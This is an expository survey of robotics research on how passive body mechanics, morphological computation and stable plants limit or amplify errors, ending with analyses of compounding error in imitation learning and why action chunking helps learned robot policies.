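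Water may not correct an error in an underwater robot's depth. A rigid robot whose weight equals its buoyancy has little tendency to return to its old depth, and a soft one with air inside can be unstable. As it sinks, the water squeezes the air into a smaller volume, which reduces its buoyancy and makes it sink faster. In contrast, a sealed balloon that doesn't stretch settles at one height because the surrounding air gets thinner as the balloon rises, though the wind still carries it along.

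Moving water can even supply the power to travel. In 2006 David Beal and colleagues reported that a dead trout moved upstream in the wake of a cylinder. Water flowing past a cylinder sheds swirls on alternate sides, which push the flow first one way and then the other. The trout's flexible body bent in time with the swirls. Lift acts at right angles to the local flow, so when the flow arrives at an angle $\varphi$ to the stream, part of the lift points upstream. It exceeds the drag if

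$$\tan\varphi > \frac{D}{L}$$

where $L$ is lift and $D$ is drag. If lift is four times drag, an angle of about 14 degrees is enough. This simplified account works for swirls on either side, because the lift changes sides with the flow. Sándor and Gros (2024), in *Self-organized attractoring in locomoting animals and robots*, cite the trout as an example of a body that performs part of the computation for movement. The experiment shows that a body can draw energy from a wake. It doesn't show that the trout would return to a chosen place after a push, and in a smooth stream the same fish would drift away.

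### When the surroundings change

The main weakness of all these corrections is that they work only in particular surroundings. Hoffmann and Pfeifer call the range of conditions in which a passive walker works "extremely narrow", since it needs a slope of the right angle. Friction with the table helps turn a pushed block flat against a moving fence, and on ice the first touch could send the block spinning away. A gust can tilt a glider faster than its tail brings it back. Very soft wrists can sag under the gripper's weight when the robot reaches sideways, according to *Four-Axis Adaptive Fingers Hand*.

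*Robust and Resilient Soft Robotic Object Insertion with Compliance-Enabled Contact Formation* (Shirasaka, Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation to show how much of the help from the surroundings can disappear. A robot with a soft wrist made a fixed series of movements to touch a round peg to the surface beside a hole, slide it to the hole, straighten it and push it in. The researchers then changed the conditions and ran 30 trials under each one. They also tested a recovery system in which GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, judged each movement from images and arm positions and chose new movements after a failure.

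| Change | Fixed movements | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Friction up to five times higher | 43% | 100% |
| Hole up to 20 mm away, peg tilted up to 5° | 57% | 90% |
| Both | 47% | 83% |

Increasing friction alone cut the success rate by more than half, even though the robot's commands were the same and the hole was in the expected position. Shirasaka and colleagues note that a similar, earlier method in *Towards Generalized Robot Assembly* also performed poorly when friction was high.

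When the wrist no longer corrected the error, it still limited the contact force, so the robot could safely try again. The recovery system then used sensing to make the correction. On a real robot, this combination succeeded in 29 of 30 trials with a misplaced hole, half of which also had a tilted peg. The researchers didn't vary the friction in these trials. In the one failure, the AI model proposed too large an adjustment.

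People can shape the surroundings to keep the correction reliable. Hennessey tested three aluminium chamfers and found that a peg needed 18 to 29% more energy to cross the two straight ones than the third, which had a calculated best slope. Donald and Pai, in *On The Motion of Compliantly-Connected Rigid Bodies in Contact, Part II*, developed software that predicts how flexible parts will move on contact, so that designers can change parts that are hard to assemble. *Accurate Pose Estimation Using Contact Manifold Sampling for Safe Peg-in-Hole Insertion* (2025) describes a robot that estimates the position of a hole by touch, but its pegs still have rounded edges to guide them in.

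This reply works well in a factory, where the same people choose the parts, the grippers and the lighting. It is weaker for a household robot, which handles objects that nobody designed for it. A well-made chamfer also doesn't help if the policy selects the wrong hole, because it guides the peg into that hole just as smoothly.

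## How much of the control can a body take over, and at what cost?

A chamfer guides a peg, and springy legs correct a stride. Without them, the controller would have to do this work. The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer and his colleagues described such cases as "morphological computation", by which they meant that a well-shaped body takes over part of the computation from the controller. If they are right, we can ask how much of the computation the body does, and whether it still does it when the controller makes errors. But people use the term for different things, and some of them do not involve computation in the ordinary sense.

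### What "morphological computation" means

Pfeifer used the term "morphological computation" as a metaphor for offloading computation from the controller to the body. A passive walker walks down a ramp without a computer, while a rigid humanoid needs a great deal of calculation to walk, so the walker's legs seem to do the calculation instead. In *Simple or complex bodies?*, Hoffmann and Müller (2017) reply that this calculation is hypothetical, because nobody started with a walking program and moved it into a pair of legs. They also find it hard to imagine a real task that a designer could shift smoothly between brain and body.

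A body can take over small parts of the control. For example, a humanoid's joint control loops calculate the torque that a spring and a damper would produce, and a designer could replace part of such a loop with a real spring. The spring would make that part of the calculation unnecessary, but this doesn't show that the spring itself calculates anything.

In 2006 Chandana Paul described a robot whose body helps it follow a logical rule. The robot has one driven wheel and two on-off inputs. One circuit turns the wheel if either input is on, and another lifts the wheel off the ground if both are on. The robot therefore moves only if exactly one input is on, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither circuit could compute XOR alone, because each is a single artificial neuron that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. The body supplies the missing step, because the wheel can't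 move the robot when it spins in the air. This counts as computation only if someone interprets the robot's movement as an answer.

### How a network of springs computes

Bodies can also compute in a stricter sense, by turning input numbers into the right output numbers. Hauser, Füchslin and Nakajima (2014) explain how in *Morphological Computation*, using reservoir computing, a machine-learning technique. In simulation, the body is a network of masses joined by nonlinear springs, which don't stretch in proportion to the force on them.

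The input is a signal $u(t)$ that acts as a force on the network. The masses move, and because they have inertia, their positions depend on recent forces as well as the present one. Sensors measure the length $x_i$ of each spring, and a computer (the "readout") multiplies each length by a fixed weight $w_i$ and adds the results:

$$y(t) = \sum_i w_i\,x_i(t)$$

To train the system, someone feeds in an input with a known answer, records how the springs respond, and calculates the weights that bring $y$ closest to that answer. This is linear regression, which is fast and always finds the best weights for the recorded data. Training does not change the springs.

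Suppose the task is to square an input $u$. One spring stretches by $u + 0.1u^2$ and another by $u - 0.1u^2$. Five times the first stretch minus five times the second is exactly $u^2$. The readout only multiplies by constants and adds, so the squaring must come from the springs. Likewise, the readout has no memory, so its answer can depend on earlier inputs only if the springs are still moving because of them. Hauser and colleagues conclude that the body supplies all the nonlinearity and memory the task needs.

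Additional readouts let one body perform several computations on the same input at once. Researchers have also used real objects in place of simulated springs. A bucket of water helped a computer tell vowels apart, a silicone octopus arm ran its own feedback controller, and a four-legged robot used its flexible spine to control its walking.

The network has to be stable, meaning that the effects of its past gradually fade. If a small difference in its starting position didn't die out, the same input could produce different answers, so in this case passive stability is a requirement for the computation rather than a result of it.

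### Feeding the output back

A spring network in which the effects of past inputs fade can't keep walking by itself, because it comes to rest when the input stops. In *The Role of Feedback in Morphological Computation with Compliant Bodies*, Hauser, Ijspeert and colleagues (2012) present a theory in which feedback into the body is both necessary and sufficient for the body to generate its own repeating movements. The readout's output becomes a force on the network, and the network's motion produces the next output. In simulation, they trained spring networks to make many different rhythmic movements by adjusting only the weights of this linear feedback.

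The training takes place with the loop open. A computer feeds the desired rhythm into the body in place of the readout's output and records how the springs respond. If the recordings contain no noise, the weights reproduce the rhythm almost perfectly, but as soon as the loop closes, tiny rounding errors drive the motion away from it. Hauser and colleagues explain that noise in the recordings prevents this, because the data then include states close to the rhythm as well as on it. The regression therefore finds weights that return the motion to the rhythm from nearby states, making it a stable limit cycle. In the octopus arm, the sensors and surroundings supplied enough noise by themselves.

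This limit cycle is not passively stable because it depends on sensors, trained weights and an actuator. If the readout fails, the springs settle and the rhythm stops. A body can therefore supply all the nonlinearity and memory that a movement requires and still be unable to continue the movement when its controller fails.

### Scoring the body's share

Zahedi and Ay (2013), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, tried to measure the body's contribution from a record of what a robot does. They treat the body and its surroundings together as the "world". Let $W$ be the world's present state, $W'$ its next state and $A$ the controller's action. One of their scores is

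$$MC_W = \frac{1}{\ln|\mathcal W|}\sum_{w',w,a} p(w',w,a)\,\ln\frac{p(w'\mid w,a)}{p(w'\mid a)}$$

where $|\mathcal W|$ is the number of possible states. The fraction compares two predictions of the next state, one from the present state and the action together and one from the action alone. If the present state adds nothing to the prediction, the fraction is 1 and the score is 0. Their other score, $MC_A$, starts at 1 and falls as the action becomes more useful for predicting the next state.

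A simple example is a machine that starts each step either upright or fallen, with equal probability, and stays that way whatever the command. Its controller picks one of two commands by tossing a coin. The next state that occurs has a probability of 1 given the present state and one half given only the command, so the fraction is always 2 and $MC_W = \ln 2/\ln 2 = 1$, the highest possible score. $MC_A$ is also 1, because the command doesn't affect the next state.

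But this machine corrects nothing, and once it has fallen it stays down. If it instead always ends the step upright, the next state is certain whatever the present one is, so the fraction is 1 and $MC_W$ is 0. Zahedi and Ay discuss the cases in the first three rows below, and the others follow from the same formulas.

| What the machine does | $MC_A$ | $MC_W$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stays as it is | 1 | 1 |
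| Goes to the state commanded | 0 | 0 |
| Ends in either state at random | 1 | 0 |
| Stays upright, and gets up from half its falls | 1 | 0.31 |
| Always ends upright | 1 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the score falls as the machine gets better at recovering. $MC_W$ measures how strongly the present state affects the next one, including through errors that persist. $MC_A$ is closer to a measure of protection, since wrong commands don't affect a machine with a score of 1. But correct commands don't affect it either, and a machine that falls over at random gets the same score. Hoffmann and Müller object that maximising these scores would produce a machine that resists control, which is of little use to an engineer.

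Zahedi and Ay simulated a pendulum that a controller kept turning at about one revolution a second, and calculated versions of the scores that need only sensor readings. When the controller responded only to large speed errors and its sensor had no noise, it stopped acting after about two seconds. The $MC_A$-type scores were then close to 1, and the $MC_W$-type scores reached about 0.54, their highest value in the experiment. The pendulum had no friction, so its mechanics would not have removed any remaining error in its energy.

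When the controller instead corrected the speed at every step, the $MC_A$-type scores stayed close to 1 while the $MC_W$-type scores fell almost to zero. The action now depended entirely on the present state, so the data couldn't separate the action's effect from the state's. Zahedi and Ay did not say which result was right. The same problem can arise with a learned policy that always gives the same command for the same observation.

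The scores also depend on where the line is drawn between body and controller. In a thought experiment by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, a small vehicle has light sensors wired directly to its motors. It seems right to give the body a score of 0 if the wires count as part of the controller, and 1 if they count as part of the body. The same question applies to a humanoid's balance loops.

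### Counting the bits in a movement

*Control effort* approaches the question from the other side, as the least information a controller needs to produce a given movement. If signal $i$ can take $n_i$ different values and changes $m_i$ times during the movement, the information in all the signals is at most

$$I = \sum_i m_i \log_2 n_i$$

A motor command with four possible values that changes ten times a second carries up to 20 bits per second. In *Muscles Reduce Neuronal Information Load* (2020), Haeufle, Wochner and colleagues made the signals in simulated movements coarser until the movement failed. They measured control effort as the information in the coarsest signals that still worked, adjusted for how often each value occurred.

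Researchers compared bodies driven by muscles with bodies driven by ideal motors at the joints. An arm controlled by a learned policy had to bring its fingertip within 2.5 centimetres of a target and hold it nearly still. A two-legged walker had to stay upright and within 6% of its usual speed.

| Signals made coarser | Pointing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to muscles | 67.5 bits/s | 1,490 bits/s |
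| Sensor signals, muscle-driven body | 222.5 bits/s | 1,290 bits/s |
| Commands to joint motors | 310.3 bits/s | 3,280 bits/s |

The muscle-driven bodies needed less information in both tasks. Haeufle and colleagues attribute this to the muscles' immediate resistance and the smoothing effect of their slow activation. They conclude that the reduction comes from the body rather than the particular controller.

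The walking result is weak support for that conclusion because the two walkers were controlled differently. Reflexes controlled the muscle-driven walker, while motors made the other walker's joints follow a recording of the first. With different settings, the same motor controller needed 6,460 bits per second, so the choice of settings mattered about as much as the choice between muscles and motors. The pointing result is better evidence because the same learning algorithm trained both arms. The muscle-driven arm also had a sensor delay of 30 milliseconds, and adding that delay to the motor-driven arm raised its control effort further.

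Control effort indicates tolerance of errors better than the scores do, because rounding a command introduces a small error. Low control effort means that the movement still works despite many such errors, but it doesn't show what happens after a large wrong command, or whether the body would return to its course after a push. Control effort also differs from the minimum in the data-rate theorem, which applies to the best possible controller. Haeufle and colleagues warn that a robot at that minimum would be "just on the verge of instability", so nobody would run one there. They estimate that MABEL, a real two-legged walking robot with springs in its drive, processes about 64,000 bits per second.

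### The dispute over computing bodies

Pitti, Nakajima and Kuniyoshi (2024), in *Informational Embodiment*, propose that engineers treat the whole body as a communication channel. A motor that can take 1,024 positions offers as many choices as ten motors with two positions each, or five with four. In general, if a precise device has $R_X$ states and a crude one has $R_Y$, the number of crude devices needed is

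$$k = \frac{\log R_X}{\log R_Y}$$

Pitti and colleagues argue that animals achieve precise movement by combining imprecise muscles and nerves. Contact reduces the number of possible combinations. Three fingers with three positions each have 27 combinations when they move freely, but only three when they hold an object and have to move together. Pitti and colleagues infer that contact should make control easier. They acknowledge that roboticists find such coordinated actions the hardest of all, and suggest that this is because the constraints are hard to identify. They also predict that soft robots, with their many possible states, will eventually outperform today's designs.

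Hoffmann (2025), in *The body is not there to compute*, replies that bodies evolved to act in the world and survive, and that animals have nervous systems to do the computing. Nobody designed the passive walker to compute, and he argues that saying it does implies that everything computes. He and Müller cite a stricter standard, on which a physical system computes only if someone translates an abstract problem into the system's physical state and translates the result back. A spring network with a trained readout can meet this standard, but a passive walker can't. Hoffmann regards the spring networks and Paul's robot as demonstrations with little practical use so far, and prefers to say that the body "facilitates" control.

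Hoffmann also disputes the informational account as a guide to design. On that account, redundancy is waste, but an arm with spare joints can reach the same point in several ways and work around a stuck joint. If every combination of ten switches gives an arm a different posture, one wrong switch always gives the wrong posture. Hoffmann expects that removing redundancy would make animals brittle in unexpected situations. Pitti and colleagues partly allow for this when they say that having a few more sensors than the minimum gives some protection if one fails.

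Counting states also leaves out how a body moves between them. A hanging pendulum and an upright one can have motors with the same 1,024 positions, but after a push the hanging one swings back while the upright one falls. Hoffmann therefore prefers the mathematics of dynamical systems, which McGeer used to explain the passive walker's stability. He challenges his opponents to describe or design such a walker with information theory.

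On the evidence so far, Hoffmann has the better case about design. Whether to call what a body does "computing" matters less, and he and Müller agree that engineers need not care. But the offloading metaphor can mislead anyone predicting the effects of a controller's errors. It suggests that brain and body divide a fixed amount of work, so a robot with a simple controller must have a body that will keep doing its share when the controller errs. The spring network with feedback is a counterexample, because its rhythm depends completely on a controller that only multiplies and adds.

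### Do stable bodies learn faster?

A stable body might still make a learned controller easier to train, because a robot that doesn't fall at once can try more movements and learn more from each attempt. The small MIT walker's quick training was an early sign of this.

Agrim Gupta and colleagues studied this on a larger scale in 2021, with simulated creatures made of jointed limbs. Each creature learned to move by trial and error, then competed with others on how well it had learned. The winners' offspring inherited a slightly altered body but none of the learned behaviour. Later generations learned faster, even though the competition rewarded only final performance. Creatures that evolved on varied terrain also learned new tasks better than those that evolved on flat ground. The researchers attributed the faster learning to bodies that were more physically stable and used less energy.

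This is suggestive, but evolution changed the creatures' shape, mass and joints together, so the experiment doesn't show how much stability alone contributed. It also used no real robots.

In one of two earlier simulations that Hoffmann and Müller describe, Josh Bongard found that robots evolved robust behaviour sooner if their bodies changed along the way, so a robot need not have its final body while it learns. In the other, Elmar Rückert and Gerhard Neumann varied the link lengths, stiffness and friction of a four-link pendulum that had to keep its balance. Some bodies could balance with simple controllers, but the best body depended on the controller. More complex controllers, whose commands varied over time, performed much better across all the bodies, so a suitable body simplified the task but did not make up for a weak controller.

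Designing a body and its controller together (co-design) is difficult because each new body needs a new or retrained controller, and every added choice about the body multiplies the number of combinations to test. Evolution Gym, a set of test tasks that Jagdeep Bhatia and colleagues released later in 2021, included algorithms that built simulated soft robots from small blocks and trained a controller for each. The evolved robots often outperformed ones that people had designed, but no algorithm found a robot that could do the hardest tasks. Simulated designs can also fail in reality, and testing real bodies is slow and expensive. Hoffmann and Müller point out that guaranteeing how a robot will perform requires a mathematical model of its body and controller.

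### What stability costs

A body can't tell a wrong command from a right one. Suppose that a joint has a spring of stiffness $k$ and a damper of strength $c$, and that its moving parts are light enough to ignore. After a motor applies a constant torque $u$ for a time $t$, the joint has turned by

$$\theta(t) = \frac{u}{k}\left(1 - e^{-kt/c}\right)$$

Let $k$ be 50 newton-metres per radian, $c$ be 10 newton-metre-seconds per radian and $u$ be 5 newton-metres. A wrong command that lasts a tenth of a second turns the joint by 2.3 degrees, or by 0.7 degrees with four times the damping. But with the extra damping, a correct command of the same size takes 1.8 seconds to bring the joint nine-tenths of the way to its final angle, instead of less than half a second.

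A stiffer spring speeds up the response, but the motor has to push harder to hold the joint away from its resting angle. With four times the stiffness, the same 5 newton-metres hold it only a quarter as far away. A controller can also speed up a heavily damped joint by making the motor push harder at first, if the motor has torque to spare. More generally, Hauser and colleagues call a stable body a low-pass filter, which follows slow commands but responds weakly to fast ones. For the same reason, designers of fighter aircraft give up some stability for a quicker response.

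Passive protection also reduces precision, especially when it comes from softness. A hand holding a one-kilogram object sags by about five centimetres on a mounting with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, but by only half a millimetre at 20,000 newtons per metre. A controller can compensate by aiming higher, but only if the weight is known or measured. Soft bodies are also harder to model, and control engineers prefer systems that respond in simple proportion to commands. Factory robots therefore have stiff bodies and controllers that cancel whatever effects the body still has.

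A body that takes over much of the control also tends to suit only one task. The passive walker is the extreme case, but even the coffee-bag gripper, which adapts to many objects, can only pick things up. Hoffmann and Müller call tasks that a well-tuned body can solve completely "the exception rather than the rule".

Even within one task, the best body can change from moment to moment. For example, Hoffmann and Patni note that a walking leg's muscles should be largely passive while the leg swings forward but stiff when it hits the ground. A spring with one fixed stiffness can only be a compromise between the two. Adjustable stiffness avoids the compromise, but the protection then depends on the controller, as it does with preflexes.

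## Does a stable machine keep a learned controller's errors small?

A learned policy may send 50 commands a second, most of them slightly wrong. How much these errors matter depends largely on whether the plant damps or amplifies them in the steps that follow.

Let $x_t$ be the robot's deviation from its intended motion at step $t$. If every command adds the same small error $e$, and the plant multiplies the existing deviation by $r$ at each step, then

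$$x_{t+1} = r\,x_t + e$$

The factor $r$ is below 1 if the plant's growth rate is negative, 1 if the rate is zero, and above 1 if it is positive. The table shows the deviation, starting from zero, for an error of 0.01 per step.

| $r$ | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | about 1,380 |

With $r = 0.9$ the deviation never exceeds $e/(1-r) = 0.1$, because at that size the plant removes as much in each step as the next error adds. With $r = 1$ the errors add up, like the position error of the cart in the first section. A real robot would have fallen or hit something long before its deviation reached 1,380. After ten steps the deviations of the three plants are still similar, so a short trial may not be enough to tell the plants apart.

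### The general condition

Real robots have many joints and don't respond in simple proportion to commands, so theorists use a more general condition called incremental input-to-state stability. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, define its exponential form by comparing two runs of the same plant. One run has states $x$ and commands $u$, the other has $x'$ and $u'$, and for every such pair

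$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

The double bars denote the size of a difference. The constant $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a difference that remains after each step in the long run. The constant $C$, at least 1, allows for differences that grow at first. For example, suppose $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + y_t$ and $y_{t+1} = 0.9y_t$. An error of 1 in $y$ shrinks at every step, but it feeds into $x$, so the error in $x$ grows to almost 3.9 before it shrinks too.

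If no command is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the sum is at most $C\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$, however long the task lasts. For the plant with $r = 0.9$, $C$ is 1 and $\rho$ is 0.9, which gives the same limit of $10\varepsilon$.

This condition is demanding because it must hold for every pair of starting states and every sequence of commands. Strictly, even a hanging pendulum with friction fails it. A rod that starts exactly upright stays there, while one that starts slightly tilted swings down, so the gap between their positions grows. Most real machines can meet the condition only within some region, much as they have a limited basin of attraction.

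### When the error depends on the deviation

So far the error has been the same whatever the robot was doing. But a policy reads the robot's state and responds to it, and the response itself can be wrong. Suppose that the right policy would leave the plant with $r = 0.9$ alone, and the learned one feeds back $0.2x$ by mistake. Then

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + 0.2\,x_t = 1.1\,x_t$$

and the stable plant now behaves like the unstable one in the table. The backwards sensor wire in the section on unstable machines did the same thing, but here a modest mistake in training is enough.

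The general condition still holds in this case. It limits the deviation to a multiple of the command errors, but now the command errors grow with the deviation, so the limit grows as well. Suppose that the command error is at most $\varepsilon + \kappa|x|$, where $\kappa$ is the strength of the wrong feedback. If the robot starts on course, its largest deviation $D$ satisfies $D \le C(\varepsilon + \kappa D)/(1-\rho)$, and therefore

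$$D \le \frac{C\varepsilon}{1-\rho-C\kappa}$$

as long as $C\kappa$ is less than $1-\rho$. The plant with $r = 0.9$ tolerates wrong feedback of up to 0.1. At 0.05, the worst deviation doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. A plant with $r = 0.5$ tolerates up to 0.5. So passive stability fully covers errors that don't depend on the state, and gives only a limited margin against those that do.

Imitation learning, the common way of training robot policies, makes such mistakes likely. A person or another controller (the expert) performs the task many times, and the policy learns to copy the recorded commands. If it learns only by matching the recordings, this is called behaviour cloning. A good expert stays close to the intended motion, so the recordings contain few deviations and little information about how the commands should change when one occurs. When the policy errs, the robot enters situations that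 the recordings hardly cover, so the policy errs more and the robot moves further from the intended motion. Researchers call this compounding error.

### Two plants with identical demonstrations

One might expect a stable plant to prevent compounding error, especially with a competent expert. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that it doesn't always. Their argument uses two plants that the learner can't tell apart. With one choice of numbers, the first is

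$$x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + 0.3y_t + u_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = -0.3x_t + 0.6y_t + v_t$$

and the second is

$$x_{t+1} = -0.95x_t + 0.3y_t + u_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.6y_t + v_t$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the commands. Both plants are stable if the controller sends nothing. In the first, $x$ would grow by itself, but it pushes $y$ down, and $y$ then pulls $x$ back.

The demonstrations start with $x = 0$. The expert commands $u = -0.3y$, which exactly cancels the effect of $y$, so $x$ stays at zero while $y$ fades. The recordings look the same for both plants, so the learner can't tell from them which plant it has.

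A policy that copies the expert also sends $-0.3y$. It must also respond when $x$ isn't zero, but the demonstrations never show how. If it adds a response of $ax$, the deviation $x$ is multiplied at each step by $1.2 + a$ on the first plant and by $-0.95 + a$ on the second. The first plant is stable only if $a$ is between −2.2 and −0.2, and the second only if $a$ is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value stabilizes both. With the best compromise, $a = -0.125$, the deviation grows by 7.5% a step on either plant, or about 37-fold in 50 steps.

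Copying the expert causes the trouble because the policy cancels $y$, which removes the pull that limited $x$ on the first plant.

$x$ starts at zero, so something must also cause the initial deviation. In the full construction, some demonstrations begin in a different region, where the expert follows a curved rule that a limited number of recordings can't determine exactly. The policy therefore makes a small error on its first step, which pushes $x$ away from zero.

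The resulting theorem says that for any learning method there is a plant in the family on which the error in operation is at least a constant times

$$1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n$$

up to a cap. Here $H$ is the number of steps in the task and $\varepsilon_n$ is the error on the demonstrations that a good method can achieve with $n$ of them. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and more than 17,000 for 200. The result covers any method that learns only from the recordings, including ones that know the cost of each mistake. On plants that may be unstable, the factor is $2^H$.

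### Exceptions to the theorem

This is a worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues describe several ways to avoid it. If the designer knows the machine's dynamics, the search can exclude policies that would make the machine unstable. If the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the intended motion, ordinary behaviour cloning works, and the error grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

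The bound for stable plants also applies only to simple policies, which respond smoothly to the present state, have no memory, and whose randomness, if any, doesn't depend on the state. The construction fails if any of these restrictions is dropped. For example, a policy with memory could use the response of $x$ to its first few commands to identify which plant it is controlling. The bound for unstable plants doesn't have these restrictions, but it requires a plant with many state variables, at least 43 for a task of 100 steps.

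The researchers also simulated their difficult stable plant. They compared policies trained by behaviour cloning with a controller that sent no commands and one that sent random commands. The two untrained controllers made larger errors at first, but the plant kept those errors from accumulating, and both eventually did better than every learned policy. During one training run, the policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its deviation rose when it controlled the plant, so anyone checking only the held-out error, as is usual, would have thought the policy was improving.

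The comparison shows that wrong feedback can be worse than no feedback on a stable plant, but it doesn't show how often this happens on an ordinary robot. Simchowitz and colleagues had designed the plant to be difficult. The comparison also measured deviation only in the one direction where the expert's motion stays at zero, so it didn't account for the fact that a robot that sends no commands does no work.

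The learned policies varied widely in performance, and plain behaviour cloning did worst. Diffusion policies, which produce commands by gradually refining random numbers, did better. They improved further when they sent four or eight commands at a time without checking the sensors in between.

### Sending commands without looking

Roboticists call this last practice action chunking. The policy reads the sensors, predicts a sequence of commands, and sends several of them before it reads the sensors again. Most recent robot policies run in open loop this way, although control engineers usually advise against it. *WB-WAM*, from the first section, carries out 20 steps at a time.

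Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain how action chunking can help. The later commands in a chunk don't respond to deviations that arise after the chunk begins, so the controller's wrong feedback acts only once per chunk, while the stable machine shrinks deviations at every step.

The plant with $r = 0.9$ and the wrong feedback of $0.2x$ can illustrate this. Suppose that the policy predicts a sequence that would suit a different plant, one with $r = 0.5$. On that plant the deviation would shrink to 0.7 of its size at each step, so the predicted commands are $0.2x$, $0.14x$, $0.098x$ and so on. If the robot carries out $\ell$ of them before it looks again, the chunk multiplies its real deviation by

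$$2(0.9)^{\ell} - (0.7)^{\ell}$$

| Commands per chunk, $\ell$ | Factor per chunk | Deviation after 60 steps, from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 304 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 8.8 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

A chunk of six commands makes this combination stable again, even though the policy still responds wrongly. Sending no commands would work even better, leaving a deviation of 0.002 after 60 steps.

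Zhang and colleagues prove a general version for plants that meet the incremental condition in open loop. The chunk has to be longer than

$$\frac{\log\big(\mathrm{poly}(L, C)\big)}{\log(1/\rho)}$$

where $L$ measures how sharply the policy's commands can change with the state, and $\mathrm{poly}$ stands for a polynomial. The error in operation is then at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task lasts. Because of the logarithm in the numerator, even a policy with strong feedback needs only a moderately long chunk. The weaker the plant's own contraction, the longer the chunk has to be.

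The proof assumes that the predicted sequence would stabilise some plant, although not necessarily the real one. If the policy in the example violated this assumption by holding its first command of $0.2x$ for the whole chunk, the deviation would approach twice its starting size, and longer chunks wouldn't help. Zhang and colleagues list the assumption as a limitation of their work.

In Tool Hang, a simulated task that requires a precise insertion, slightly longer chunks of commands greatly increased the success rate, even though the policy had exact information about the state and copied an expert without memory. The gain came mainly from executing the longer chunks, because a policy that predicts a long sequence but carries out only the first command still applies its incorrect feedback at every step.

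On an unstable plant, chunking removes necessary corrections. With $r = 1.1$, a deviation grows 6.7-fold over 20 steps without feedback. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, chunking performed very badly.

### Adding noise to the demonstrations

If the system is unstable in open loop, the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's commands as the robot carries them out. The noise pushes the robot off course, so the recordings show how the expert brings it back.

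In the example with two plants, noise in $u$ would move $x$ away from zero. The expert would respond with $-1.2x$ on the first plant and $+0.95x$ on the second. A learner could then tell the two plants apart and copy the right response.

Errors and noise both reach the robot through the policy's commands, so they push it in the same directions. Noise therefore causes the largest deviations, and produces the most examples of recovery, in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the noise doesn't have to cover every direction equally.

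The recording must contain the command the expert intended, not the noisy one the robot carried out. On HalfCheetah, recording the noisy commands was catastrophic, while recording the intended ones improved the policy. The training data should also include some demonstrations without noise, because noisy runs drift away from the intended motion, and a policy trained only on them would learn too little about that motion.

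Zhang and colleagues prove that with a mixture of the two, and if the expert keeps the plant stable, the error grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. The theorem assumes that the plant and the policies respond smoothly, which suits flight better than assembly, where forces change abruptly on contact. People may also hesitate to add noise to the movements of a dexterous hand that is holding something fragile.

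### Motor loops in place of mechanics

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for chunking applies only if the plant is stable in open loop. They note that robot arms usually get this stability from low-level controllers, such as the PD loops described in the first section. The guarantee therefore no longer applies if those loops fail.

How well the loops limit errors also depends on the type of command. If each command gives an absolute position, the arm ends the step roughly at that position, and the next correct command almost completely erases an earlier error. If each command gives a displacement from the arm's current position, a single wrong command shifts the arm permanently unless someone corrects it, so $r$ is 1.

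Neither kind of command makes objects stable. If a wrong movement pushes a cup ten centimetres across a table, the motor loops can bring the hand back to its intended path, but the cup stays where it was pushed. The policy then reaches for the cup in a situation that differs from the demonstrations.

### Other explanations for chunking

Chunking can help for reasons other than stability, so its success alone doesn't show that robots are stable enough to absorb their policies' errors.

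Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, agree that chunking reduces compounding error but attribute this to the delay between sensing and acting. An older sensor reading was taken when the robot had drifted less, so it is more like the readings in the demonstrations. A policy that chooses a new command at every step, based on a reading from several steps earlier, has the same advantage.

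Their theory covers plants that never magnify a deviation, with policies whose commands change no more than the state does. Errors can still double at every step. For example, if $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$ and the policy sends $u = x$, then $x$ doubles. Over $H$ steps this gives a factor of $2^H$. With chunks or delays of $k$ steps, the worst case falls to about

$$(k+1)^{H/k}$$

For a task of 100 steps, this is 26 billion with $k = 10$ and 2,601 with $k = 50$, compared with about $10^{30}$ for $2^H$. These worst-case figures are too high to predict what a robot will do, but they show that delay and chunking have the same advantage in theory. Delay has the opposite effect on an unstable plant, where an error grows while the controller waits.

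Lazzati and colleagues then compared success rates in simulation, on 90 household tasks from a benchmark called Libero and on Tool Hang.

| How the robot used its policy | Libero | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|
| One command from the latest reading | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Chunks of commands | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| One command from an older reading | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| One command, with a random delay each step | 93.6% | 71.8% |

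On Libero, delay alone did slightly better than chunking. On Tool Hang, it closed only half of the gap to chunking, while the random delay came much closer. Lazzati and colleagues' explanation is that a chunking policy has learned to predict the same command from readings of many different ages, and that combining these predictions evens out some of their individual errors.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to memory. People often pause or line things up several times before they act. A policy that sees only the last two camera frames can't tell how long it has been waiting, so it may pause forever or keep lining up a part without inserting it. Chunking commits the robot to a course of action long enough to get past these points.

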